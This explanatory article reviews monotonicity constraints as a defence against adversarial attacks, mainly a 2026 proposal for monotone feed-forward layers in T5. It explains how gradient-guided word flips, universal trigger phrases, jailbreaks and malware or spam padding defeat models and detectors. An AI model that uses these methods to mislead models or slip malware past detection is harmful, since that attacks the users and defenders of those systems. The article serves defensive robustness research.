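# Monotonicity constraints as a defence against adversarial attacks on language models

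## Monotone functions, Transformer layers and attacks on text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, usually one word or piece of a word at a time. An attacker can often wreck its output with a small, well-chosen change to the input. A monotonicity constraint is one of many proposed defences. It restricts the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that raising an input to some part of the network can never lower that part's output. Researchers had long used the constraint in other kinds of model before Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied it to one component of a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*.

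The monotonicity constraint is an inductive bias, a built-in restriction or preference that makes a model learn some functions rather than others. Suppose someone has the sale prices of thirty flats and wants to predict price from floor area. One small flat sold for more than a larger one next door. A curve that can take any shape will dip between the two. Someone who assumes, before seeing the data, that extra space never lowers the price will instead draw a curve that passes between them and keeps rising. If the assumption is right, it helps because one odd sale no longer makes the curve dip. If larger flats on that street really do sell for less, it makes the predictions worse.

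*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes two ways to bias a network towards monotonicity. "Soft" monotonicity adds a penalty during training whenever the model breaks the rule on a training example. "Hard" monotonicity builds the rule into the architecture, so that the network cannot break it on any input. The difference matters for defence because an attacker can choose inputs quite unlike the training data, where a penalty gives no guarantee.

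### Monotone functions and non-negative weights

For a function of a single number, monotone means that the output never falls as the input rises. Networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so the definition needs a way to say that one vector is at least as large as another. The usual choice is the coordinatewise order: $x \le x'$ if every entry of $x$ is no greater than the matching entry of $x'$. A function $f$ is then monotone if

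$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

This order is partial. The vector (1, 2) lies below (3, 2), but (1, 5) and (3, 2) are not comparable, because going from one to the other raises one entry and lowers the other. Monotonicity puts no direct condition on such a pair. It also doesn't limit how much the output can change. For example, $f(x) = 1000x$ is monotone, but any increase in $x$ raises the output by 1000 times as much.

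A small network shows how to guarantee the property. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_2 = \sigma(2x_1 + x_2 - 2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, which the network applies to each unit's sum. In this example, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is flat below zero and rises above it. At the input (1, 1), both hidden units equal 1 and $y = 2$. Raising $x_1$ to 2 changes the hidden units to 2 and 3, so $y = 5$.

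Raising an input cannot lower this network's output, whatever values the inputs take. Each input enters each sum with a weight of zero or more, so raising it cannot lower the sum. The constants −1 and −2 don't affect this, because they are the same for every input. The activation never falls as its argument rises, so the hidden units cannot fall either. The output adds the hidden units, again with non-negative weights, so it cannot fall. If the weight on $h_2$ is made negative, so that $y = h_1 - h_2$, the same rise in $x_1$ lowers the output from 0 to −1, and the network is no longer monotone.

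The argument carries over to a network of any depth. Cooper and colleagues set it out in two steps: each layer with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation is monotone, and feeding the output of one monotone function into another gives a monotone function. The same fact shows up in the derivatives. For a two-layer network $g(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, the matrix of slopes is

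$$J = W_2 \,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 x + b_1)\big)\, W_1,$$

a product of matrices with no negative entry, so every output has a slope of zero or more in every input.

Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. The function $-\max(0, -x)$ has two negative weights but never falls as $x$ rises, because the second reverses the effect of the first. Designers choose non-negative weights because they are easy to enforce. Ordinary training would push some weights below zero, so the network stores an unrestricted number for each weight and uses, for instance, its square or absolute value.

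### What a Transformer block does

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector called its hidden state. In T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, each hidden state has 512 entries. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks, and the model computes its output from the last block's hidden states.

Each block begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token, attention computes a weight for each token available to it, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In the sentence "the drug is not safe", attention can bring information from "not" into the hidden state at "safe".

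The feed-forward layer comes next and transforms each token's hidden state separately. In T5-small, it expands the state from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies an activation function, and compresses the result back to 512. It is a larger version of the two-input network above, except that in an ordinary Transformer its weights may have either sign. A feature that attention has just brought in can therefore increase some of the layer's outputs and decrease others, and the layer can also cancel it entirely.

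Attention and the feed-forward layer each have a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the hidden state it received. This addition preserves monotonicity, because $h + g(h)$ is monotone whenever $g$ is.

Normalization breaks monotonicity. It rescales the numbers in a hidden state to a standard size, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through many blocks. The version in T5 divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies it by a learned scale. Leaving out that scale, the vector (1, 1) stays as it is, but (7, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2). Raising the first entry from 1 to 7 therefore lowers the second from 1 to 0.2. Attention also breaks monotonicity, because its weights sum to one and more weight on one token means less on the others. Cooper and colleagues made only the feed-forward layers monotone, so their Transformer is not monotone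 as a whole.

### Three kinds of attack on text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. This is roughly the definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The best-known cases are photographs in which an attacker has changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker has less freedom with text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount and replacing it may change the meaning.

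Some attacks use gradients to choose which characters or words to replace. Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient used in these attacks is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input, so an attacker can use it to find replacements that raise the loss. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this to a model that sorted news stories into four topics. Changing one letter of the word "mood" in a story about Soweto's centenary moved the model from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When it could change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack fooled the model on more than 90% of the stories it tried, even counting only mistakes made with 90% confidence. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

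Whole-word replacement is much harder to do fairly, because a new word can change the correct answer. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the model should change its classification. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, they could produce only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, about 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. An attack without these limits may succeed far more often, but some of its successes will be texts whose meaning has changed.

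A trigger phrase is a short string of tokens that causes errors when placed before or after almost any text. The attacker searches for it once and then reuses it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports three words that cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. It also reports attacks on models trained on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, a single added word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%.

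Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this safety training. Automated searches produce some jailbreaks, and people write others by hand in ordinary prose. Word replacement and trigger phrases, as used above, raise a model's error, but a jailbroken model may give a fluent, accurate answer that is exactly what the user asked for. It fails by answering a request it was trained to refuse.

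Vassilev and colleagues note that some automated jailbreaks grew out of gradient-guided techniques like HotFlip, but aim to make the model comply rather than make an error. A defence that hampers gradient-guided search might therefore hamper some jailbreaks too. But a test that counts classification errors or bad summaries does not measure whether a model still refuses what it should.

### How researchers describe and score an attack

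Clean performance is how well a model does its task when nobody is attacking it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked examples on which the damage passes a set threshold. This threshold varies considerably, and success rates measured under different thresholds are not comparable. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a wrong label and, in some tests, a minimum confidence as well. Wallace and colleagues, attacking models that answer questions about a passage, counted a success only when the model returned the exact phrase the attacker had chosen. Cooper and colleagues counted any degradation of more than 10%.

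The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the threshold. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. Their definition also includes an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Testing against such an attacker is necessary because a defence may make the gradients uninformative without removing the damaging inputs, a problem known as gradient masking.

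An attacker without access to a model's weights can use a transferred attack, which is prepared on one model and tried on another. Wallace and colleagues searched for SNLI trigger words using the gradients of two models, then tried the words on a third model that they had not used in the search. Its accuracy on the same class of sentence pairs also fell almost to zero.

Attacks also differ in how they may change the input. An additive attack may add content but not remove any. Inserting a trigger phrase is additive because it leaves the original text intact, while replacing a word is not additive because it removes the old word.

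### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Many defences lower clean performance, and the usual explanation is that models rely on cues that are useful but fragile. For example, Wallace and colleagues found that the SNLI trigger words lined up with known biases in the dataset, where certain words tend to occur with certain labels. A model that has learned this shortcut scores higher on an ordinary test, but an attacker can exploit it. Removing the cue weakens the attack but also lowers the test score. Such shortcuts can also fail without an attacker when conditions change between training and use, as *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out.

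*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and it constructs a case in which no classifier can avoid that conflict. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot shift it far enough to matter. There are also many weak features, each leaning slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with an average of 0.03 in the label's direction and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the sign of that mean, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

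A better classifier cannot avoid this problem. Suppose it is right on 99 of every 100 clean examples. In five of the hundred, the strong feature points the wrong way while the weak ones point the right way. The classifier can make only one error, so when the two conflict it can follow the strong feature at most one time in five. The attacker then creates the same conflict in the 95 examples where the strong feature is right, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, whereas one that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attack.

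The theorem shows that such data can exist, but it does not show whether real data are like that. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked four standard image datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures, images with different labels were at least three times as far apart as the distance an attacker is usually allowed to move them. With gaps that wide, an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because one that assigns each image to the nearest class will withstand any attack that moves the image less than half the gap. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent. But proving that such a classifier exists is not the same as training one, and Vassilev and colleagues still called the trade-off "inherent" in 2025. That is a fair description of the accuracy most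 defences lose in practice, but the theorem does not show that every task has this trade-off.

Distances between pixels do not carry over to text, where changing one word can reverse the correct answer. One text experiment improved robustness without losing accuracy. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on attacked stories, its error on clean stories fell from 8.27% to 7.65%, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, which is still high. A monotonicity constraint, unlike these methods, prevents an input from counting against an output, whether doing so would be a fragile shortcut or a sound inference. The theorem and the image measurements are therefore no guide to how much accuracy a model will lose under the constraint.

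## The case for monotone feed-forward layers

Cooper and colleagues object that existing defences respond to weaknesses already found, whether through safety training, output filters or adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them). They wanted a property that would come from the network's design and hold before anyone attacked it. They chose monotonicity partly because much reasoning in language seems to work that way. For example, extra evidence for a conclusion should not weaken it, an added safety instruction should not make a model less constrained, and a more serious risk should not make the model's answer more permissive.

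Their examples are pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other. "The medication has side effects" ranks below "The medication has severe side effects and requires medical supervision", and "Explain this process" ranks below "Explain this process safely without providing actionable steps". They want the hidden states to preserve this order, so that the network's representation of severity or caution is at least as high for the stronger prompt as for the weaker one. Two prompts about different drugs may not be comparable, in which case the constraint does not apply.

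### Cancellation in feed-forward layers

In an ordinary Transformer, a feed-forward layer can lower the value that represents severity because an unrelated feature went up. This occurs when positive and negative weights happen to offset each other, even though no word in the text, such as "not" or "except", signals a reversal. Cooper and colleagues call this implicit cancellation and argue that it is a key contributor to brittle behaviour, since an attacker who finds the right words can trigger it. They propose leaving attention unconstrained, so that it can bring in negation, contrast and exceptions by linking tokens, and restricting the feed-forward layers to refining the result in a way that preserves order.

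They do not measure how much cancellation happens in these layers or how much of a model's brittleness it explains. Some findings by other researchers about where models handle negation fit the proposal well. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how the openly available models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complete phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the early layers, attention carried "not" to the position of the word it negates. In the middle layers, it carried a combined meaning to the end of the phrase, where the model picks its next word. For "not gas", attention's output favoured "solid". For more than 80% of the prompts, the words that attention favoured most included some that fitted the negated phrase. For more than 30%, the words it suppressed most included some related to the negated concept. Later feed-forward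 layers amplified words that fitted the negated meaning.

When its inputs rise, a monotone layer can raise its outputs but cannot lower them. It can therefore raise "solid" when "not" and "gas" are both present, but it cannot lower "gas" in response to "not". A model that handles negation mostly by building a new meaning might therefore lose fairly little under the constraint. However, Zhou and colleagues judged feed-forward layers by their direct effect on the answer, so they would have missed an earlier layer that helped to build "solid".

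In the same study, Zhou and colleagues also found a fault in attention, which Cooper and colleagues leave unconstrained. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the plain prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. When Zhou and colleagues blocked later attention layers from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, the score on negated prompts rose to 67.8% at the best cut-off point. Those layers had been promoting words merely associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

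Two smaller studies support the proposal, but only weakly. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found that a few attention heads (attention computations that run side by side in a layer) in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small had most of the influence on how it responded to negation. Switching those heads off weakened the response on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside set of 360 pairs. They intervened only on attention, so they could not have found negation in the feed-forward layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested feed-forward layers, in one model on one task. The researchers had expected these layers to suppress the wrong answer, but the layers mainly reinforced the answer that attention had already favoured.

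However, there is good evidence that feed-forward layers routinely remove features. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what each feed-forward unit detects with what it writes back, across 12 language models. Units in the early and middle layers tended to add more of the feature they had detected, while units in later layers tended to remove it. This supports the premise that cancellation happens in feed-forward layers. It also makes monotonicity constraints look riskier, because Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the removal is useful and sharpens the model's next-word prediction. They studied only the weights, so their results cannot show whether an attacker could exploit these units.

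Cancellation occurs in attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. In the small four-layer model examined in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), six attention heads in one layer together erased about 91% of an earlier head's output. This kind of erasure can still happen in a monotone Transformer.

Brittleness may also arise, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues, because networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their combined effect can activate a feature that is absent from the input. If this is the main cause, banning negative weights does not remove it, because a layer that cannot subtract can still add up many small unwanted activations.

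Other designers have kept negation inside the feed-forward layer and tried to make it explicit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes hidden units that compute "A and not B" by multiplying the degree to which A is present by one minus the degree to which B is. The layer is deliberately not monotone, since a rise in B lowers the unit's output.

### Boolean circuits and traffic

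Cooper and colleagues compare their design to a monotone Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that uses AND and OR but never NOT. Switching one of its inputs from false to true can never switch its output from true to false. Suppose a circuit must approve a drug when a doctor has prescribed it and the patient has no allergy. The circuit needs a NOT gate if its inputs are "prescribed" and "allergic", but only a single AND gate if they are "prescribed" and "not allergic". In the second case, the negation is part of the input, where anyone can see it and no later gate can undo it.

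In the analogy, attention supplies the negated inputs and the feed-forward layers are the gates. The match is loose because every Transformer block has its own attention, which can introduce a new negation partway through. The model therefore has more freedom than a monotone circuit, in which every negation has to enter at the start, but a later block can also undo what an earlier one established.

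Their other analogy comes from control theory, the study of how to keep systems such as power grids within safe limits. A system is monotone if starting from a higher state, with higher inputs, can never lead to a lower state later. "Higher" can be defined by orders other than the coordinatewise one. For example, *Monotone Control Systems* gives an order on pairs of numbers in which going up means that the first number rises and the second falls. Engineers can pick an order that suits the system, much as Cooper and colleagues pick directions in the hidden state.

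In a monotone system, checking a few extreme cases can cover all the others. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies this to a simulated freeway with 1,000 segments. Each segment begins with a traffic density between 0 and 5, and the road counts as unsafe if any segment goes above 40. More cars at the start, or more cars entering, can never mean fewer cars later, so the fullest starting state with the heaviest inflow gives an upper limit for every other case. The paper's method extends this by dividing the range of possible states into boxes and checking only the corners. It proved the freeway safe with 151,001 simulator runs in about nine minutes. One rival method had not converged after 12 hours, and another ran out of memory.

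This is a real guarantee, and a similar one would be desirable for language models. But it depends on the whole system being monotone and on every state higher than an unsafe state also being unsafe. A Transformer with unconstrained attention does not meet the first condition. Cooper and colleagues accept this and offer the analogy as intuition.

### The monotone layer

The construction begins with a fixed matrix $A$ of $p$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of a hidden state. Each row is a direction chosen to stand for a meaning, such as the severity of a risk. Multiplying a hidden state $h$ by $A$ gives its semantic coordinates,

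$$s = Ah,$$

a list of $p$ numbers that give the state's value along each chosen direction. One hidden state ranks at or below another when all of its semantic coordinates do:

$$h \preceq h' \iff Ah \le Ah'.$$

This is only a preorder, because two different hidden states can have the same semantic coordinates, and then each ranks at least as high as the other. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the semantic coordinates are the entries of the hidden state, and the order is the usual coordinatewise one.

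The new layer replaces the usual feed-forward update with

$$F(h) = h + A^\dagger g(Ah).$$

Here $g$ is a network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations that maps $p$ numbers to $p$ numbers. The first $h$ is the residual connection. The matrix $A^\dagger$ is a right inverse of $A$, so $AA^\dagger = I$. It turns a desired change in the semantic coordinates into a change in the hidden state that produces it exactly. Such a matrix exists whenever the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, and the standard choice is $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$.

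The proof that $F$ preserves the order is short. Suppose $h \preceq h'$, so that $Ah \le Ah'$. Because $g$ is monotone, $g(Ah) \le g(Ah')$. Then

$$AF(h) = Ah + AA^\dagger g(Ah) = Ah + g(Ah) \le Ah' + g(Ah') = AF(h'),$$

and so $F(h) \preceq F(h')$. Cooper and colleagues call a Transformer monotone with respect to its feed-forward layers if every one of those layers has this form.

When $p$ is smaller than $d$, the layer is restricted by more than the sign of its weights. The network $g$ takes only the $p$ semantic coordinates as input and can change the hidden state only along $p$ directions, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer in T5-small can use and change all 512 dimensions of the hidden state.

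### An example with two coordinates

Take hidden states with three entries and two semantic coordinates, the first for the severity of a risk and the second for the need for supervision. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\dagger = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Severity is the sum of the first and third entries, and supervision is the second entry. For $g$, take a network with a single hidden unit:

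$$u = \max(0,\; s_1 + s_2 - 2), \qquad g(s) = (0.5u - 1,\; u).$$

All its weights are zero or more. The constants −2 and −1 are biases, which the constraint does not restrict. Suppose the two medication prompts produce the hidden states in the first row below.

| | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 2, −1) |
| Semantic coordinates before | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
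| Hidden unit $u$ | 1 | 3 |
| Output of $g$ | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 3) |
| Semantic coordinates after | (1.5, 2) | (3.5, 5) |
| Hidden state after | (0.75, 2, 0.75) | (4.25, 5, −0.75) |

The stronger prompt ranks above the milder one before the update, even though the third entry of its hidden state is lower. The stronger prompt still ranks higher after the update, on both coordinates.

Severity for the milder prompt nevertheless falls from 2 to 1.5, because the bias of −1 outweighs the 0.5 that $g$ adds. A monotone layer can lower a coordinate, but it cannot give the stronger of two comparable inputs a lower result than the weaker one. Cooper and colleagues write as if the layer could only strengthen what is already there, which is not quite what they prove.

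An unconstrained layer can do that. Changing the weight 0.5 to −1 makes the first output of $g$ equal to $-u - 1$. Severity is then 0 for the milder prompt and −1 for the one that mentions severe side effects, although no word in the stronger prompt justifies a lower severity. This is the implicit cancellation that Cooper and colleagues want to rule out.

### Keeping the weights positive during training

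Like other designers of monotone networks, Cooper and colleagues store an unrestricted number $v$ for each weight. They convert it with the softplus function instead of a square or an absolute value:

$$\phi(v) = \log(1 + e^v).$$

A stored value of 2 gives a weight of about 2.13, a value of 0 gives 0.69, and a value of −5 gives 0.0067. Softplus never reaches zero, so the weight stays positive wherever training moves $v$, and every semantic coordinate has at least a small influence on every output of $g$. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), on neural networks that model how materials behave, uses softplus for the same reason, which is that standard training methods then work without a separate step to enforce the constraint.

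Positive weights need careful initialization. An ordinary network begins with small random weights of both signs, whose contributions largely cancel, but positive weights have nothing to cancel them. If every $v$ began at zero, a unit that added up 512 inputs of 1 would receive about 355. Sartor and colleagues warn that poor initialization in such networks can immediately push activations into their flat regions, which slows training badly. Cooper and colleagues therefore begin with every $v$ well below zero and every bias at zero, so that at first $g$ returns values near zero and $F(h)$ is close to $h$.

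The replacement covered all the feed-forward layers in T5-small, six in the encoder, which reads the input, and six in the decoder, which writes the output. Together these layers held about 40% of the model's parameters. With $g$ near zero, the modified model does not start out behaving like the original but almost as if those layers had been deleted, and further training has to make up for what they did.

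### Choosing the directions

Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to obtain $A$. The first is to train linear probes on pairs of prompts in a known order, such as the two about medication. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state, with weights trained so that the sum indicates some property of the text. Each probe's weights become one row of $A$. The second way is to take a few directions from existing classifiers, such as one that detects dangerous requests.

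Both methods assume that a meaning corresponds to a direction, which is sometimes a good approximation. Zhou and colleagues could tell from a single direction whether a phrase contained "not", with almost perfect accuracy by the fourth layer. But "not" is a single word that is either present or absent, whereas severity and caution come in degrees and depend on context.

Cooper and colleagues fix $A$ before they impose the constraint, then continue training the rest of the network. Their proof holds for any fixed $A$ with independent rows, whether or not those rows represent anything meaningful. It therefore cannot show that a direction that tracked severity when $A$ was fixed still tracks it after training.

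### Claims and disclaimers

Cooper and colleagues say that their method makes a pretrained Transformer monotone without degrading its performance on standard benchmarks, which they call "lossless distillation". "Lossless" is too strong, because their summary scores fell slightly. They also say that the resulting model is more robust to adversarial and jailbreak attacks, although they did not test jailbreaks. They attribute this robustness to the architecture alone, since they used no adversarial training, extra data or new training objective. In their summarization experiment, the success rate of a HotFlip attack was 69% against the original T5-small and 19% against the monotone model.

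They present the result as a challenge to the view that strong architectural constraints inevitably make large networks harder to train or less expressive. They attribute this view to Sartor and colleagues, but Sartor and colleagues describe such problems in the usual monotone designs and then propose a design that eases them.

Cooper and colleagues claim monotonicity only for the Transformer's feed-forward layers. They offer no certificate, meaning a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed, and they say that monotonicity does not prevent every attack.

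Normalization may weaken even the guarantee for a single layer. T5 normalizes the hidden state before the feed-forward layer but not on the residual connection around it. If the monotone version keeps that arrangement, the update is $h + A^\dagger g(A\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$. Normalization can reverse the order of two hidden states before $g$ is applied, so the proof would not cover the full step from $h$ to the layer's output.

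Readers would need the code to know how Cooper and colleagues handled this. The paper appeared on 2 February 2026, and no revised version, public code or follow-up experiment seems to have followed by early December. The paper does not give the value of $p$ or the source of the $A$ used in the experiment, which could have been probes, classifiers or the identity matrix, so another team could not rebuild the model from the description alone.

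## The case from malware and spam detection

In malware and spam detection, a monotonicity constraint can provide a proof that all attacks that only add material (additive attacks) must fail. Cooper and colleagues do not offer such a proof for their Transformer. People who disguise malware usually have to keep the code that does the damage, but they can pad the file with as much harmless material as they like. Spammers can likewise add ordinary words to a message without removing the sales pitch.

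Padding works very well against ordinary detectors. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained spam filters on two public collections of emails and then attacked them with full knowledge of the filters' weights. Adding the same seven words to every spam message in the first collection got all of them past the filter, and four words were enough in the second.

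### Why padding cannot lower the score

A simple detector checks a file for a list of features, adds up the weights of the features it finds, and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold. Two such detectors, for example, might each have a threshold of 4.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Non-negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reads saved passwords | 3 | 3 |
| Switches off the antivirus program | 2 | 2 |
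| Has a help menu | −2 | 0 |
| Can print | −2 | 0 |

A piece of malware that reads saved passwords and switches off the antivirus program scores 5 on both detectors, so both flag it. Its author then adds a help menu and a print function that the malware never uses. The ordinary score drops to 1, so that detector no longer flags the file, but the non-negative score stays at 5. If training had given the help menu a small positive weight instead of zero, the non-negative score would have gone up.

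The same holds for any detector of this form. Let $x$ list the features of the original file, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let $x'$ list those of the padded file. The change in score is

$$w^\top x' - w^\top x = \sum_{i\ \text{added}} w_i \ge 0.$$

The proof holds however much the attacker adds, however they search for harmless features, and even if they know every weight. But it only covers malware that the detector flagged before the padding, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the malware to remove a suspicious feature. Fleshman and colleagues accept these limits, but argue that forcing attackers to rewrite their malware, which is harder than padding it, has some value in itself.

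The constraint can also cause false positives. Suppose a harmless maintenance tool reads saved passwords and temporarily switches off the antivirus program, but also has a help menu and can print. It scores 1 on the ordinary detector, which lets it through, and 5 on the non-negative one, which flags it. Raising the threshold above 5 would clear the tool but miss the malware. The ordinary detector separates the two programs only until the malware's author adds the help menu and the print function, because they then have exactly the same features.

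A monotone detector runs into this problem whenever a harmless program has all the suspicious features of a malicious one. The constraint does less harm when the detector uses more features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the problem affects 32% of Android malware when detectors use 10,000 features, 14% when they use 100,000, and 3% when they use every feature they can extract.

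### Features that an attacker can lower

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot remove a feature that raises the score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, checked this assumption before training anything. They started from an existing detector for Windows programs. Attackers who knew the model could evade it by changing five features on average. The researchers then assessed whether an attacker could easily switch each feature on, switch it off, do both or do neither.

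Incer and colleagues dropped the features that an attacker could set either way, and kept at least part of 8 of the 13 categories. For example, they dropped network addresses, because an attacker can move to another server or use a proxy, but kept the library functions that a program imports. Malware usually needs the functions it imports, so removing one takes work, while adding an unused one is trivial. A program can load the same library either at the start or while running, and an attacker can easily swap one method for the other. That would have switched one feature off and another on, so they merged the two into a single feature.

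Incer et al. (2018) trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, under a monotonicity constraint, using a dataset of more than a million programs. The detector caught 62% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless files, a detection rate about 13% below that of a regular classifier with unrestricted features. They call this drop the "cost of security". The two classifiers differed in both the constraint and the features they used, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from each.

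Designers may also misjudge what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because a malware author can easily remove one but would struggle to get one from a trusted authority. But Microsoft has described several malware families that carried trusted signatures, including the LockerGoga ransomware. In many such cases, the attackers got the signatures by impersonating registered businesses. A detector that lets a valid signature lower the score has no guarantee against these attackers, even if it is monotone in the features its designers chose.

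Some kinds of data suit the assumption better. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to the log of what a program does while it runs. Because the log only grows, the malware score can never fall, and a program that crosses the threshold stays flagged. This makes the method suitable for checking programs as they run on a user's machine.

Monotonicity is not enough when attackers can change useful features in either direction. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one of five properties that a designer can impose. Another limits how far a single feature that attackers can easily change can move the score, and another stops such features from reversing a high-confidence verdict. The designer can also reverse the direction of the monotonicity constraint. For instance,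 a Twitter account with more followers should look less suspicious, because followers cost money.

In their training method, a verifier searches for inputs that break one of the properties, and training then corrects the classifier on those inputs. The two steps repeat until the verifier can find no more. A classifier for Twitter spam accounts that met five properties at once caught 5.4% less spam than an unconstrained one, and its false-positive rate was 0.1% higher. That is a modest loss in accuracy, though a Twitter account has far fewer features than a program or an email.

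### Results on malware and spam

Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative versions of two malware detectors and two spam filters. One malware detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The other is a linear classifier that checks for particular six-byte sequences.

| Detector | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, non-negative | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, non-negative |
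|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Six-byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The attack on MalConv added an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and used gradients to choose its contents. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences let every file evade the six-byte detector.

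Most of MalConv's lost accuracy came from missed malware. The ordinary version caught 97.2% of it and the non-negative version 88.8%, while the share of alarms that were correct barely changed. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs. The 2006 spam result is harder to defend. The share of spam caught fell from 99.3% to 82.0%, and a larger share of the messages it flagged were legitimate. About two thirds of those emails were spam, so a filter that flagged everything would have been right 66% of the time.

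Fleshman and colleagues expected no file to get past the non-negative MalConv, so they looked into the 0.6% that did. MalConv pads every file to the same length with a special end-of-file value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than harmless ones, so the network had learned to treat this padding as slight evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file replaced some of the padding, which lowered one of the network's inputs and removed some of that evidence, even though the attacker had only added content. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

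This weakness turned out to be more serious than one would expect from the 0.6% figure. In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) made 2,000 variants of one malicious program by inserting harmless-looking code at many places in its source code and recompiling it. Non-negative MalConv missed 99.92% of them, slightly more than ordinary MalConv did. Because the variants all came from one program, the percentage is a poor guide to malware in general, but the evasions do show that the guarantee fails for this network.

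Kargarnovin and colleagues trace the failure to the way MalConv reads its input. MalConv first turns each byte into a vector of eight learned numbers, and replacing one byte with another can raise some of those numbers and lower others. Making all later weights non-negative does not help, because the numbers they multiply can still fall. Inserting source code also changes the compiled bytes so much that many of the patterns MalConv relied on disappear, so its effect on the network's input is closer to replacement than addition. Language models similarly start by turning each token into a learned vector.

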